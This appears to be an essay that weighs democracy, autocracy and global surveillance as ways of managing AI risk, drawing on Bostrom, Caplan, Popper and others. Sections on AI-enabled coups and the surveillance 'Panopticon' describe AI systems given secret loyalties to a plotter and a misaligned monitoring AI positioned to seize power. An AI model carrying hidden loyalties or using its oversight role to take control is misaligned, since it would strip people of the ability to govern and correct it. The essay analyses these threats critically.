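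In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt report that nine out of ten constitutions contain provisions for emergencies. They found that natural disasters of similar severity killed more people in countries whose constitutions gave the executive greater advantages in an emergency. They hadn't expected this, and they think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power. But countries may have written strong emergency powers into their constitutions because they were already fragile, in which case the powers might not have caused the extra deaths.

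Some AI emergencies would pass Lazar and Wallace's test much more easily than climate change does. If an AI system were copying itself onto computers around the world, the danger would be sudden, and a government might have only hours to shut down data centres. Democratic emergency law allows for this, because the executive can act first and the legislature and courts can review what it did. The government could have the authority to cut off the data centres' power without also having the authority to cancel an election. But a ban on training dangerous models might have to last for decades, and there would be time to pass it as an ordinary law. A government that imposed it by decree would face all the objections Lazar and Wallace raise.

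### Are democracies short-sighted?

Mittiga's argument is tempting partly because elected politicians seem to care only about the next election, and there is good evidence that voters encourage this. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American counties over several presidential elections. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparation, even though the study estimated that each dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 in future damage. Politicians who want to be re-elected therefore have an incentive to spend on relief rather than preparation, which would be disastrous if a catastrophe left no survivors to help.

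The study doesn't show that autocrats plan further ahead. The economist Mancur Olson argued that a dictator who expects to rule for decades has a reason to invest in his country, because he will profit from its growth, while one who expects a coup next month has a reason to take what he can. An insecure dictator may therefore plan less far ahead than a president with four years left in office.

Established democracies generally have better climate change laws, according to a 2013 comparison of national policies cited in an article by Democracy Without Borders, a group that promotes democracy worldwide. In *National Institutions and Global Public Goods* (2009), Michèle Bättig and Thomas Bernauer compared 185 countries between 1990 and 2004. They found that democracies made stronger commitments to limit climate change, but that the effect of democracy on emissions was ambiguous.

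An autocracy can keep to a long-term plan, but the same persistence makes it slow to abandon a bad one. China limited most families to one child for about 35 years. The rocket scientist Song Jian had pushed for the policy after reading Western warnings about overpopulation. Lazar and Wallace think economic growth explains the fall in births better than the policy does. Sen makes a similar point by comparing China with Kerala, an Indian state with high literacy and much public discussion of family size. In the late 1990s Kerala's fertility rate was 1.7 children per woman and China's was 1.9, though Kerala had used practically no coercion. China's government ended the policy only in 2015, and the country's population has been shrinking since 2022.

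Democratic governments may be more short-sighted than their citizens would be if they had time to think. In *Citizens call for sufficiency and regulation* (2023), Jonas Lage and colleagues compared the recommendations of European citizens' assemblies on climate change with official national plans. These assemblies give a roughly representative group of people expert information and several days to deliberate. They wanted much stricter regulation than their governments had planned. This suggests that voters neglect the future partly because they spend so little time thinking about it. However, people who agree to attend may care more about the climate than those who refuse, and they don't have to defend higher prices to anyone afterwards.

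Some democracies, including Switzerland, Britain, the Netherlands and New Zealand, also publish assessments of very large risks. New Zealand used to keep its assessment secret, and when the government released it, critics pointed out serious gaps. An autocracy's secret assessment may be excellent, but outsiders can't point out what is missing from it.

### The average and the spread

Two kinds of society can perform equally well on average even if one has many more great successes and disasters. Tudor reports that autocracies have been overrepresented among both the fastest-growing and the slowest-growing economies in every decade since the 1960s. China has had both economic collapse and rapid growth under Communist Party rule.

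Individual rulers seem to be part of the reason. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or an accident. The timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy, so a change in growth afterwards probably reflects the change of leader. They estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. They found a strong effect in autocracies, especially where nothing constrained the ruler, but found none in democracies. China's growth, for example, rose sharply after Mao died in 1976. But later work by William Easterly and Steven Pennings found that a leader's growth record is mostly noise, and that many autocrats famous for rapid growth may have been lucky.

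Suppose the performance of two regimes follows bell curves with the same average, 0. The standard deviation is 1 for the steady regime and 2 for the erratic one.

| | Steady regime | Erratic regime |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a result below −3 | 0.13% | 6.7% |
| Chance of a result above +3 | 0.13% | 6.7% |
| Chance of ten results in a row with none below −3 | 98.7% | 50% |

If anything below −3 means extinction, the erratic regime is about 50 times as dangerous as the steady one, despite having the same average. It has only an even chance of surviving ten leaders or ten separate crises. To be as safe as the steady regime in any one crisis, it would need an average of 3, a result the steady regime reaches only about once in 740 crises.

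But suppose a society must do exceptionally well to avoid disaster. If survival requires a result above +3, the steady regime almost certainly fails, while the erratic one has a 6.7% chance of surviving. The wide spread of results that made the erratic regime so dangerous in the earlier case makes it about 50 times more likely than the steady one to survive here.

Which regime is better therefore depends on whether safety or ruin is the default. People who expect ordinary engineering and regulation to keep AI safe should prefer the steady regime. Yudkowsky thought humanity would most likely fail at alignment, and people who share his pessimism have more reason to gamble on an unusual ruler. In this example, someone who wants only to maximise the chance of survival should choose the erratic regime if she is more than 50% confident that ruin is the default. If the erratic regime also has a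 lower average, say −0.5, she would need to be at least 73% confident. The evidence on growth and natural disasters suggests that autocracies have a somewhat lower average, though nobody knows how to convert that evidence into the units used here.

Autocracies vary widely in economic growth, but they may not vary as widely in AI safety. Even a brilliant dictator has to hear about failed safety tests from people who are afraid of him, which would make exceptional success rarer than the bell curve implies without making exceptional failure any rarer. There may also be wide variation within a democracy. American presidents face many constraints, but the heads of American AI companies make some of the most important decisions, and those companies differ a great deal in how careful they are. That variety is dangerous, even under a steady government, if the most careless company can ruin everyone,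 but it is an advantage if one company's discovery could make everyone else's AI safe.

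## Could the control meant to prevent catastrophe become one?

If one careless company or malicious person could ruin everybody, it seems reasonable to want a government strong enough to stop them anywhere in the world. Nick Bostrom has made the most careful case for control on that scale. But people might never be able to remove such a government, and a permanent worldwide tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe.

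### Drawing balls from an urn

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed or moderately harmful ones, and a black ball is one that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom puts down to luck, and it can't uninvent a technology.

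Nuclear weapons are his example of this luck. A bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Suppose a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, might have kept this to himself, but students would have worked it out sooner or later. No government could have confiscated all the world's glass and metal, and some people would have destroyed cities for revenge, for ransom or just to see what would happen.

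According to the vulnerable world hypothesis, if technology continues to develop, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade, so a technology could devastate civilisation and still leave most people alive.

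The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world today. Governments can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns. No institution can reliably make countries cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it themselves.

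He distinguishes four types of vulnerability. The race to build superintelligence is his own example of type 2a, and the other AI cases in the table are illustrations.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | A possible case in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Well-meaning people use a technology with a hidden danger | A physics experiment destroys the planet | A developer releases a model that everyone wrongly thinks is safe |
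| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Easy nuclear weapons | Anyone can download a model that designs deadly viruses |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to do something devastating | A nuclear first strike that the attacker could survive | Developers race and neglect safety |
| 2b | Many people each do a little harm, and it adds up | Much worse global warming | Employers replace staff with AI until people no longer control the economy |

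### Why Bostrom thinks policing would be necessary

Stopping all technological progress would prevent these disasters, but Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe too. Slowing only the dangerous technologies can buy time. He thinks that changing enough people's motives to halve the apocalyptic residual (those who would destroy civilisation if they could) might reduce type 1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because a new weapon might need anywhere from one user to hundreds to devastate civilisation.

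That leaves far stronger policing. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide. If each of 8,000 people tried to destroy a city and the police stopped 99.9% of them, about eight cities would still be lost. If a single successful attempt could start a pandemic that killed billions, the police would need about a 99.9987% chance of stopping each attempt to have a 90% chance of stopping them all.

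Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what this might require. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings as they arrive, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He calculates that the system could cover everyone for less than 1% of world output if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year.

Even perfect policing at home would not be enough, because one country might refuse to adopt it and because governments themselves cause type 2a disasters. Bostrom therefore thinks the world would also need global governance strong enough to settle the most dangerous disputes between states. He notes that strong domestic control may have made wars worse, since modern states used it to raise taxes and conscript soldiers. His argument therefore gives little support to authoritarian rule in one country, since well-policed dictatorships could still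 race each other to build AI.

Bostrom doesn't recommend any of this overall. He offers the hypothesis as one reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, to be weighed against opposing reasons he mostly doesn't discuss. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His argument also supports only narrow powers, covering disputes that could devastate civilisation and acts that a very large majority strongly condemns.

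One of his own worries about surveillance is that despots could use it to prevent rebellion. He also thinks people under constant observation might become "more guarded and blandly conventional". If so, the Panopticon would make a society more conformist as well as more controlled, and the engineers who already hide their worries about a dangerous project would have another reason to hide them.

Timing may be the hardest problem, because a surveillance system could take many years to build, while a dangerous discovery might allow only days to respond. Bostrom suggests that governments could build the system in advance, leave most of it switched off, and design it so that several independent bodies must approve its use. But he concedes that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", which a later government could switch on for its own purposes.

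### How totalitarian regimes ended

In his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Bryan Caplan explains why such a government might last much longer than earlier tyrannies. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, but Caplan thinks Hitler would probably have ruled for life if he had been less aggressive abroad. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their successors then relaxed the system. Nikita Khrushchev freed most of the Soviet Union's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping in effect returned most Chinese farming to private hands.

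Caplan thinks totalitarianism ended because new leaders were no longer willing to sacrifice lives and wealth to maintain it. Senior officials knew that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and this made them lose faith in their own system. He disagrees with the common explanation that totalitarian economies had stopped working, since both governments were most secure when they were starving millions of people.

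A totalitarian government can keep its officials loyal by cutting off contact with the outside world, but then it can't borrow foreign ideas and eventually falls behind its rivals. If it stays open, its future leaders may become reformers. A world government would escape this dilemma because it would have no freer neighbours for its officials to envy and no rivals to overtake it. Caplan thinks a few totalitarian states that divided the world between them, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, would also be more stable than those of the twentieth century.

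Choosing new leaders would still be dangerous for the regime. In *A Hard Act to Follow*, the historian Joseph Torigian (2023) agrees that the contests to succeed Stalin and Mao produced more reform-minded leaders, but he disputes the usual account of how those leaders won. His book on the subject emphasises personal prestige, manipulation and control of the security forces. If he is right, reform depended partly on who happened to be better at infighting, and we couldn't count on a future regime being reformed in the same way.

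Technology could make succession safer for the regime. Caplan doubts that watching ordinary citizens more closely would help much, since the later Soviet Union kept people afraid by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. The greater threat came from secret sceptics inside the party. He suggests that brain scans might expose these sceptics, genetic selection might prevent their birth, or life extension might keep the same dictator in power indefinitely.

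AI could solve the problem more directly than any of these. It could read officials' messages for signs of doubt, or replace the officials. Software can be copied exactly, so an AI that obeyed a dictator could keep carrying out his instructions after his death, without a new leader who might lose faith in them.

### Is 5% a reasonable estimate?

Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. He also gave estimates for particular circumstances.

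| If this happens | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap, and parents decide how to use it | 3% |
| The same, but with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of countries doesn't fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

These figures don't quite fit the rest of Caplan's chapter. If the risk is 25% under a world government, an overall risk of 5% means the chance of a world government is at most about 20%. But he also writes that world government seems likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries. If "likely" means at least 50%, the overall risk should be at least 12.5%. He admits that the numbers involve guesswork, so the useful part is probably his judgment that political unification matters much more than genetic screening.

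He and Bostrom also disagreed about how a world government might arise. Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might protect against totalitarianism better than the present system does, and that a country with a breakthrough in AI might subdue the rest. Caplan thought that modern communications would prevent any country from keeping such a breakthrough to itself long enough to do so. The small gap between the best closed and open models in 2026 supports him so far. But if AI systems take over AI research, even a six-month lead could become very large.

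The careers charity 80,000 Hours thinks perpetual totalitarianism is much less likely than 5%. Its profile *Risks of stable totalitarianism* argues that most long-lasting tyrannies would not last forever. Caplan's 5% figure was for totalitarianism lasting at least a thousand years, so the two estimates measure slightly different things. In another version of the profile, 80,000 Hours expects such a regime to face several obstacles. It would first have to dominate much of the world, and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change.

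If there were three such steps, each with a 30% chance of success, the chance of completing all three would be 2.7%. But the steps may not be independent, because an army of obedient machines would help a regime both conquer its neighbours and suppress its own people. If AI raised the chance of each step to 60%, the chance of completing all three would be about 22%.

### Could faster progress protect people better?

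*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Bostrom's remedy would probably increase existential risk. One of its arguments is that inventions can make each other safe, as when a good enough vaccine makes an engineered virus harmless. If every dangerous technology has an antidote, people may be safer when many inventors work at once.

Suppose an urn holds ten technologies, including a deadly one and its antidote. If people draw one at a time, the antidote comes out before the deadly technology only half the time. If they draw five at a time, it comes out before the deadly technology or in the same handful 72% of the time. This assumes that an antidote works as soon as somebody invents it. Scientists designed one of the main Covid-19 vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genome, but most people worldwide waited well over a year for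 a dose. An AI that had escaped human control might not leave that much time.

The essay also argues that a world government is unlikely to use its power to reduce these risks. Governments could already stop subsidising fossil fuels, but many continue because the subsidies benefit influential groups. Every such group would want to control a world government. To stay in power, that government would have reasons to crush dissent, suppress inventions that might create new rivals, and develop dangerous weapons for itself. States have also killed more people than terrorists have. The Mongol conquests, for example, may have killed more than 10% of the world's population.

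The argument about AI is the most convincing one here. The Panopticon would need an AI that could see what everyone was doing and alert armed officers. If that AI were misaligned, it would already have access to nearly everything it needed to take over. In Bostrom's version, people check its alerts, but they would depend on it to tell them where to look.

A reader fairly objected that the essay exaggerates what Bostrom recommends. He explicitly leaves the overall verdict open and suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks in certain biological laboratories. Narrow measures could also work for AI as long as training the most capable models requires huge data centres, because inspectors could monitor a few hundred buildings instead of eight billion people. But if better methods eventually let people train dangerous models on ordinary computers, governments might have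 to choose between much wider surveillance and accepting the risk.

### How much risk of tyranny is worth accepting?

Suppose that strong worldwide control would reduce the risk of extinction from 20% to 10%, but might lead to a permanent tyranny. Count a good future as 1 and extinction as 0. Let *t* be the chance that humanity, having survived, ends up under the tyranny, and let *w* be the tyranny's value. Without control, the expected value is 0.8. With control, it is

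0.9 × (1 − *t* + *tw*).

If tyranny is worth nothing (*w* = 0), control is better only if *t* is below 11%. If tyranny is worth half as much as a good future, the limit is 22%. The limit also depends heavily on the initial risk of extinction, as the following table shows for control that halves that risk.

| Risk of extinction | Limit if tyranny is worth nothing | Limit if it is worth half a good future | Limit if it is as bad as a good future is good |
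|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 2% to 1% | 1% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Falls from 20% to 10% | 11% | 22% | 5.6% |
| Falls from 60% to 30% | 43% | 86% | 21% |

Much of the disagreement between people who want strong control and those who fear it may come from their different estimates of the risk in the first column. Caplan wrote on Econlib (2008) that nuclear war was the only risk in the book that gave him pause, and that it wasn't clear whether the others, including AI, threatened his readers more than air travel. For someone with such a low estimate, even a small chance of tyranny is too great a risk to accept. His chapter accepts that if humanity were really doomed without decisive action, a small probability of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil. But he expects people to misjudge whether humanity is doomed, because many problems that once seemed intolerable turned out to be better than the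 attempted solution.

The calculation assumes that tyranny can't arise without control. If there were a 5% chance of tyranny even without control, and a tyranny was worth nothing, the limit in the main example would rise from 11% to about 16%, still below Caplan's 25% for a world with one government. But a tyranny that lasted a thousand years and then collapsed might be worth something. In a passage that 80,000 Hours quotes, the philosopher Toby Ord says that a dystopia is an existential catastrophe only if it destroys almost all of humanity's potential. If humanity's prospects are as good after the dystopia as they were before, he calls it a dark age.

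The number of people who could live in the future is sometimes used to argue for almost any restriction that might prevent extinction, but it is also a reason to avoid permanent tyranny. Huemer (2020) estimates that if humanity lasted a million years at about its present size, 100 trillion more people would live. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction would then mean an expected loss of 100 million lives, although most people would dismiss a risk that small. A permanent tyranny would ruin the lives of a similar number of people, so a one-in-a-million chance of causing one deserves to be taken just as seriously.

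### Whose goals would an aligned AI serve?

Aligning AI successfully could also lead to tyranny, if the AI faithfully served the wrong people. Many Americans in AI think this would be more likely if China built the first superintelligence. China's rulers censor their critics and can't be voted out. Since 2017 they have detained very large numbers of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, in camps intended to change how they think and live. In 2018, China abolished the two-term limit on its presidency, which allowed Xi Jinping to begin a third term in 2023. An AI that obeyed this government might keep it in power permanently.

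An American-led outcome would at least begin in a country with elections, independent courts and a critical press. People there can find out that their government is using AI badly and try to stop it. That is probably the best reason to prefer an American-led outcome, because nobody knows in advance which of today's values will turn out to be mistaken. The original American constitution protected the slave trade until 1808, and if an AI had permanently enforced the framers' values, slavery might still be legal in America.

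However, a president or a company's chief executive might control the first superintelligence, and it would then matter less that their country was a democracy. Chinese politics could also change, as it did after Mao. About four-fifths of the world's people live outside both China and the United States, so they would have no vote over either government's AI.

Even if an American AI were much more likely than a Chinese one to have acceptable goals, that wouldn't justify unlimited haste. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aligned AI would have a 70% chance of having acceptable goals if it were American and a 40% chance if it were Chinese. At a careful pace, the United States has a 60% chance of finishing first, and whichever country wins has an 80% chance of aligning its AI, so the chance of a good outcome is 46%. If rushing guarantees an American victory but reduces the chance of alignment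 to 60%, the chance of a good outcome falls to 42%.

A dictator's inability to align an AI would help only if he recognised it and decided not to build the system. If he built it anyway, nobody would control the AI, and it could kill everyone. Some people hope that dictators will be unable to align an AI because they punish engineers who bring bad news, but Stalin's physicists are a reason to doubt this. A dictator might not need much skill of his own, since alignment methods that safety researchers publish elsewhere could work for him too.

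This means progress in alignment isn't always good. Suppose an aligned AI is equally likely to have acceptable goals or to support a tyranny that is as bad as a good future is good. Raising the chance of alignment from 50% to 90% then raises the chance of a good future from 25% to 45%, but it raises the chance of tyranny by the same amount, so the expected value stays at zero. Alignment is worth having if acceptable goals are more likely than tyranny, so people who work on it have reason to care who will use it.

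### Selfish rulers and fanatics

Rule by a selfish dictator with a superintelligent AI might be less bad than it sounds. If AI made the world economy a thousand times larger and he kept 99% of it, everyone else could still be ten times richer on average. He might also become less cruel once nobody could threaten him. But if Caplan is right that totalitarian governments needed little of their brutality to stay in power, security alone wouldn't have ended it.

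Fanatics are more dangerous because they care how everybody else lives. A ruler who thinks that heretics deserve to suffer, or that some ethnic group should not exist, won't lose interest in them once he has all the wealth he wants. The Khmer Rouge killed around a quarter of Cambodia's people in less than four years while trying to create a society of pure peasants. Such ideologies have often faded as the founders died and their successors became cynical, but an AI that enforced the founders' beliefs might prevent that.

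Caplan argues that the danger of totalitarianism grows whenever a large movement believes the world faces a grave threat that only great sacrifices can remove. He mentions environmentalism, but people who fear extinction from AI can also hold this belief. They may be right about the threat and still attract supporters who would welcome an excuse to silence opponents.

A conformist democracy could also lock in bad values. If most voters agreed on some moral question and tolerated little dissent, they might ask for an AI that enforced their view everywhere. Bostrom worries that surveillance could help an intolerant majority do this. Later generations would have no way to withdraw the consent that the majority had given.

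### What happens when rulers no longer need people

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. *AI-enabled coups* starts from this fact and says that even today's dictators depend on others for military force and civil administration. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Within hours, 190 members had reached the chamber and voted unanimously to lift the decree. Many of the soldiers had been reluctant to use force, whereas robots that obeyed the president would not have been.

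A plot is more likely to be exposed if it needs more helpers. Suppose each person the plotter needs has a 10% chance of refusing and exposing the plot. If he needs 20 people, there is only a 12% chance that they all go along with it. If AI does most of the work and he needs only three, the chance is 73%.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, expect AI to make it easier for a few people to seize power. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to them personally. Someone at an AI developer could give a system a secret loyalty that persists after the army or the government adopts the system. A small group could also keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to design weapons, plan strategy and hack its opponents. Forethought, the institute that published the report, names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects as the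 most likely plotters in a summary also titled *AI-enabled coups*, and warns that they could succeed even in established democracies.

A coup might begin without soldiers. In an interview with Robert Wiblin (2025), *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, Davidson also described private groups building their own AI-controlled forces and elected leaders using AI to dismantle the checks on their power.

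The people who carried out a coup might lose control as well. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* on LessWrong pointed out that plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power, and couldn't easily use other people to control it at the same time. If the AI was misaligned, it could keep the power for itself, so an attempt at tyranny could end in the AI takeover that alignment researchers fear.

Davidson and colleagues propose that developers audit their systems for secret loyalties, enforce rules against misuse, and share their most capable systems with several independent groups. They also propose that governments buy AI for critical purposes from more than one supplier. These precautions are sensible, but the last two conflict with merging every laboratory into one project to prevent a race. A single project would give its director the exclusive access that a plotter would want. Sharing the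 technology reduces that danger but gives more people the opportunity to misuse it.

Automation could weaken democracy even if nobody planned a coup. In its notes to the same interview, 80,000 Hours argues that democracies flourished after the Industrial Revolution because countries needed educated and empowered citizens to compete, and that AGI is likely to reverse this. A government that gets its income from machines and has an automated army doesn't have to worry about strikes or mutiny.

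Oil wealth is an imperfect comparison for automation. Governments that live on oil revenue need less from taxpayers, and many of them are autocracies. But Norway was a stable democracy when it discovered oil, and it remained one. Countries that already have strong institutions may therefore be able to keep them after automation, especially if citizens own a share of what the machines produce. Oil states still need soldiers and police, though, so Norway's example doesn't show whether those institutions would survive if machines did those jobs too.

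### Democracies that become dictatorships

A country that builds superintelligence as a democracy may not still be one when the system becomes powerful. Hugo Chávez won a fair election in Venezuela in 1998. Six years later, his supporters in parliament enlarged the supreme court from 20 judges to 32 and filled the new seats with allies, and the country gradually became an autocracy. A leader like him could use AI to monitor opponents and replace uncooperative officials while technically obeying many laws. 80,000 Hours quotes the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who warns that AI could shift power from the public to leaders and make democracies vulnerable to "totalitarian backsliding".

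So far, countries have been able to move both into and out of autocracy. Suppose that each democracy has a 1% chance of becoming an autocracy in any year, and each autocracy has a 2% chance of becoming a democracy. In the long run, about two-thirds of countries will be democracies. Now suppose that AI makes autocracies permanent but leaves each democracy's 1% chance unchanged. After a century, about 37% of the original democracies will still be democracies, and eventually none will be.

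AI could have the opposite effect if it helped courts, journalists and voters detect abuses of power early. If democracies became permanent while each autocracy still had a 2% chance of becoming a democracy each year, about 87% of the autocracies would be democracies after a century. But rulers who already control the police and the data may adopt the new tools more easily than courts and journalists.

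## How far can this be settled by reasoning from first principles?

Nobody has seen a superintelligent AI arrive under any government, so most arguments about regimes and AI are deductions from assumptions about how rulers, engineers or voters behave. Small changes in the assumptions often reverse the conclusion. In 2013, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about how far to trust this kind of reasoning.

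### How to make anything look unlikely

Yudkowsky argued that slower economic growth would help friendly AI. Christiano replied that this required five separate claims to be true. He didn't see how anyone could give any of them more than a 50% chance, and he put the chance that all five were true below 1%. He thought the effect would be tiny even if they were.

Yudkowsky answered that almost any event looks improbable once somebody splits it into enough steps. Before 1969, a sceptic could have listed many steps supposedly needed for a Moon landing and multiplied their probabilities until a landing looked impossible, even though some steps would have turned out to be unnecessary and the list would have left out other ways of getting there. He dismissed one of Christiano's five claims as irrelevant, combined two others that he thought were really one, and gave odds for the rest.

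| Claim | Yudkowsky's odds | As a probability |
|---|---|---|
| The long-run future depends on the goals of a self-improving AI | 5:1 to 10:1 | 83–91% |
| Safety needs more work done in sequence than capability does | 2:1 to 4:1 | 67–80% |
| Growth today has more than a trivial effect on AI research | 10:1 or better | At least 91% |

If we take the last figure as 91%, these multiply to between 51% and 66%. Two careful people examined the same argument and reached estimates that differed by a factor of at least 50.

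Donald Trump's first campaign is a better-known example. Van Gelder (2016), in *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, recounts how the forecaster Nate Silver gave Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming he had to pass six stages with a 50% chance at each. Yudkowsky objected that a candidate who has passed five stages is probably stronger than he seemed at the start, so his chance at the sixth should be well above 50%. If the chances at the six stages were 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%, his overall chance would be about 14%. Trump won the nomination, although one success doesn't prove that 2% was wrong.

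Listing the steps can still be useful. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman defends a step-by-step estimate he made of whether cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. He had wanted it to work, and he thinks that writing out the steps makes a forecaster consider each one, which protects against the habit of underestimating how hard a project will be. Multiplying the probabilities is correct if every step is necessary and each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. The product *s* × *a* × *g* meets both conditions, since a good outcome needs survival, alignment and acceptable intentions.

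Yudkowsky also thought the opposite case would look even worse if someone spelled out its steps. Growth would have to make countries friendlier, the friendlier countries would have to adopt some particular policy, and the policy would have to help. Christiano replied that growth might help in several separate ways, such as better education, fewer wars along the way or wiser officials, and that only one of them had to work. If there are ten independent ways for something to help, each with a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 65%.

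But *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that this can go wrong too. If the true chance of each of the ten is 3%, the total is only 26%. A long list of possible benefits is persuasive partly because it is long. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported in 1994 that people thought someone was more likely to have died of "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than of "natural causes", though the two mean the same thing. Doctors made a similar error about a patient.

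Anyone can use the same trick against a regime they dislike. An autocracy will make AI safe only if its ruler takes the danger seriously, his engineers tell him the truth, his officials obey, foreign rivals slow down too, and he doesn't use AI to keep power forever. Giving each condition a 50% chance and multiplying them yields about 3%. The result is the same for a democracy if its success requires that voters notice the danger, politicians act before the next election, companies fail to weaken the law, the courts uphold it, and foreign rivals slow down too. A fair comparison has to break both cases into equally detailed conditions.

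Christiano worried more broadly that someone who reasoned like Yudkowsky in 1800 would have reached crazy conclusions about the future. He expected education and good government to improve decisions about AI in many small ways, and thought it odd to demand a specific scenario. Yudkowsky wanted at least one because a specific scenario reveals the weak links. He also distrusted the hope that sensible people would decide well, because he found so many stupid decisions in history books. Another reader asked whether those decisions only look stupid in hindsight.

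Christiano seems right that one detailed story shouldn't outweigh the general effects of war and peace. But general effects can only come about through particular people's decisions, so the claim that democracies decide better is of little use here until someone explains which decision about AI a democracy would get right, and why.

### What planners don't know

Philosophers and social scientists debated the limits of deduction long before anyone applied it to AI. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of people, and much of it is too local and temporary to send to a central office. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why. A ministry in charge of all AI development would have a similar problem, because the most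 important fact about a model might be something odd that one engineer noticed in its logs.

Karl Popper, in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), recommended changing one institution at a time and looking for mistakes. If a government rebuilds a whole society at once, nobody can tell which change caused which result. He also thought that such a project would need a powerful central authority, which would discourage complaints and so fail to hear about its errors. He wanted people to ask how to stop bad rulers from doing too much damage, rather than who should rule. On this view, a legislature might license large training runs for two years, see how companies respond, and then change the law. A world government would be harder to try out in this way.

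*Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the political scientist James Scott, collects examples of large plans that failed. German foresters in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species, often Norway spruce. The first planting did well, partly because the old forest had enriched the soil. The damage became obvious only after the second planting, about a century after the work began. In the 1970s, Tanzania's government moved at least five million people into planned villages, often far from the land they knew how to farm, and food production suffered.

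Scott thought the worst of these disasters needed four things: officials with a simplified picture of society, great confidence in scientific planning, an authoritarian state willing to impose the plan, and a population too weak to resist it. Officials in a democracy can easily have the same simplified picture and confidence, but their critics have a better chance of stopping the plan.

The same distrust of clever planning that counts against imposed control also counts against throwing out inherited customs. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how people in the Colombian Amazon prepare bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide compounds. They scrape it, grate it, wash it and leave parts of it for two days before baking. Boiling removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, so a sensible person might skip the other steps. Her family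 could then be slowly poisoned over many years, and she would probably never discover why. Portuguese traders took manioc to Africa without these methods, and chronic cyanide poisoning is still a problem there.

Someone at a technology company who abolishes the requirement for a second signature because she can't see its purpose may be making the same mistake. Hayek thought a free society depended on customs. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), he argued that a state can keep coercion to a minimum only where most people voluntarily conform to certain principles. Conformity may therefore protect against authoritarian rule, since people who already follow shared rules need less policing.

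Customs can also be deadly. The Fore people of Papua New Guinea used to eat their dead relatives as a mark of respect, which spread kuru, a fatal brain disease that can take decades to appear. Australian colonial officials suppressed the practice in the 1950s, and the epidemic slowly ended. In this case an outside authority was right to override a tradition. Because the harm was delayed in all three cases, the foresters, the Fore and a cook who skipped the washing could not easily connect it with its cause.

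This tradition of thought gives a reason to be careful about changing either a tight society or a loose one, but it doesn't show which is better at handling AI. A government that forced conformity on the Netherlands might fail as the foresters did, and so might one that tried to abolish Norway's strict norms because an economist couldn't see their purpose.

### When there may be no second attempt

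The standard reply, from Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), is that people learn to manage ordinary dangers by making mistakes, but they can't learn from a mistake that kills everyone. He concluded that we can't necessarily rely on institutions and moral norms that grew out of experience with other kinds of risk. Frontier AI developers have had less than a decade with models anything like today's, compared with the many generations Amazonian cooks had to work out how to prepare manioc.

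How much this damages Popper's method depends on what share of failures are irreversible. Suppose each of ten generations of AI has a 10% chance of a serious failure. If one serious failure in 50 is irreversible, the chance of an irreversible failure over the ten generations is about 2%, and developers can learn from the other failures. If every serious failure is irreversible, the chance is 65%. The attack on Hugging Face was recoverable, though its lessons may not apply to a much more capable system.

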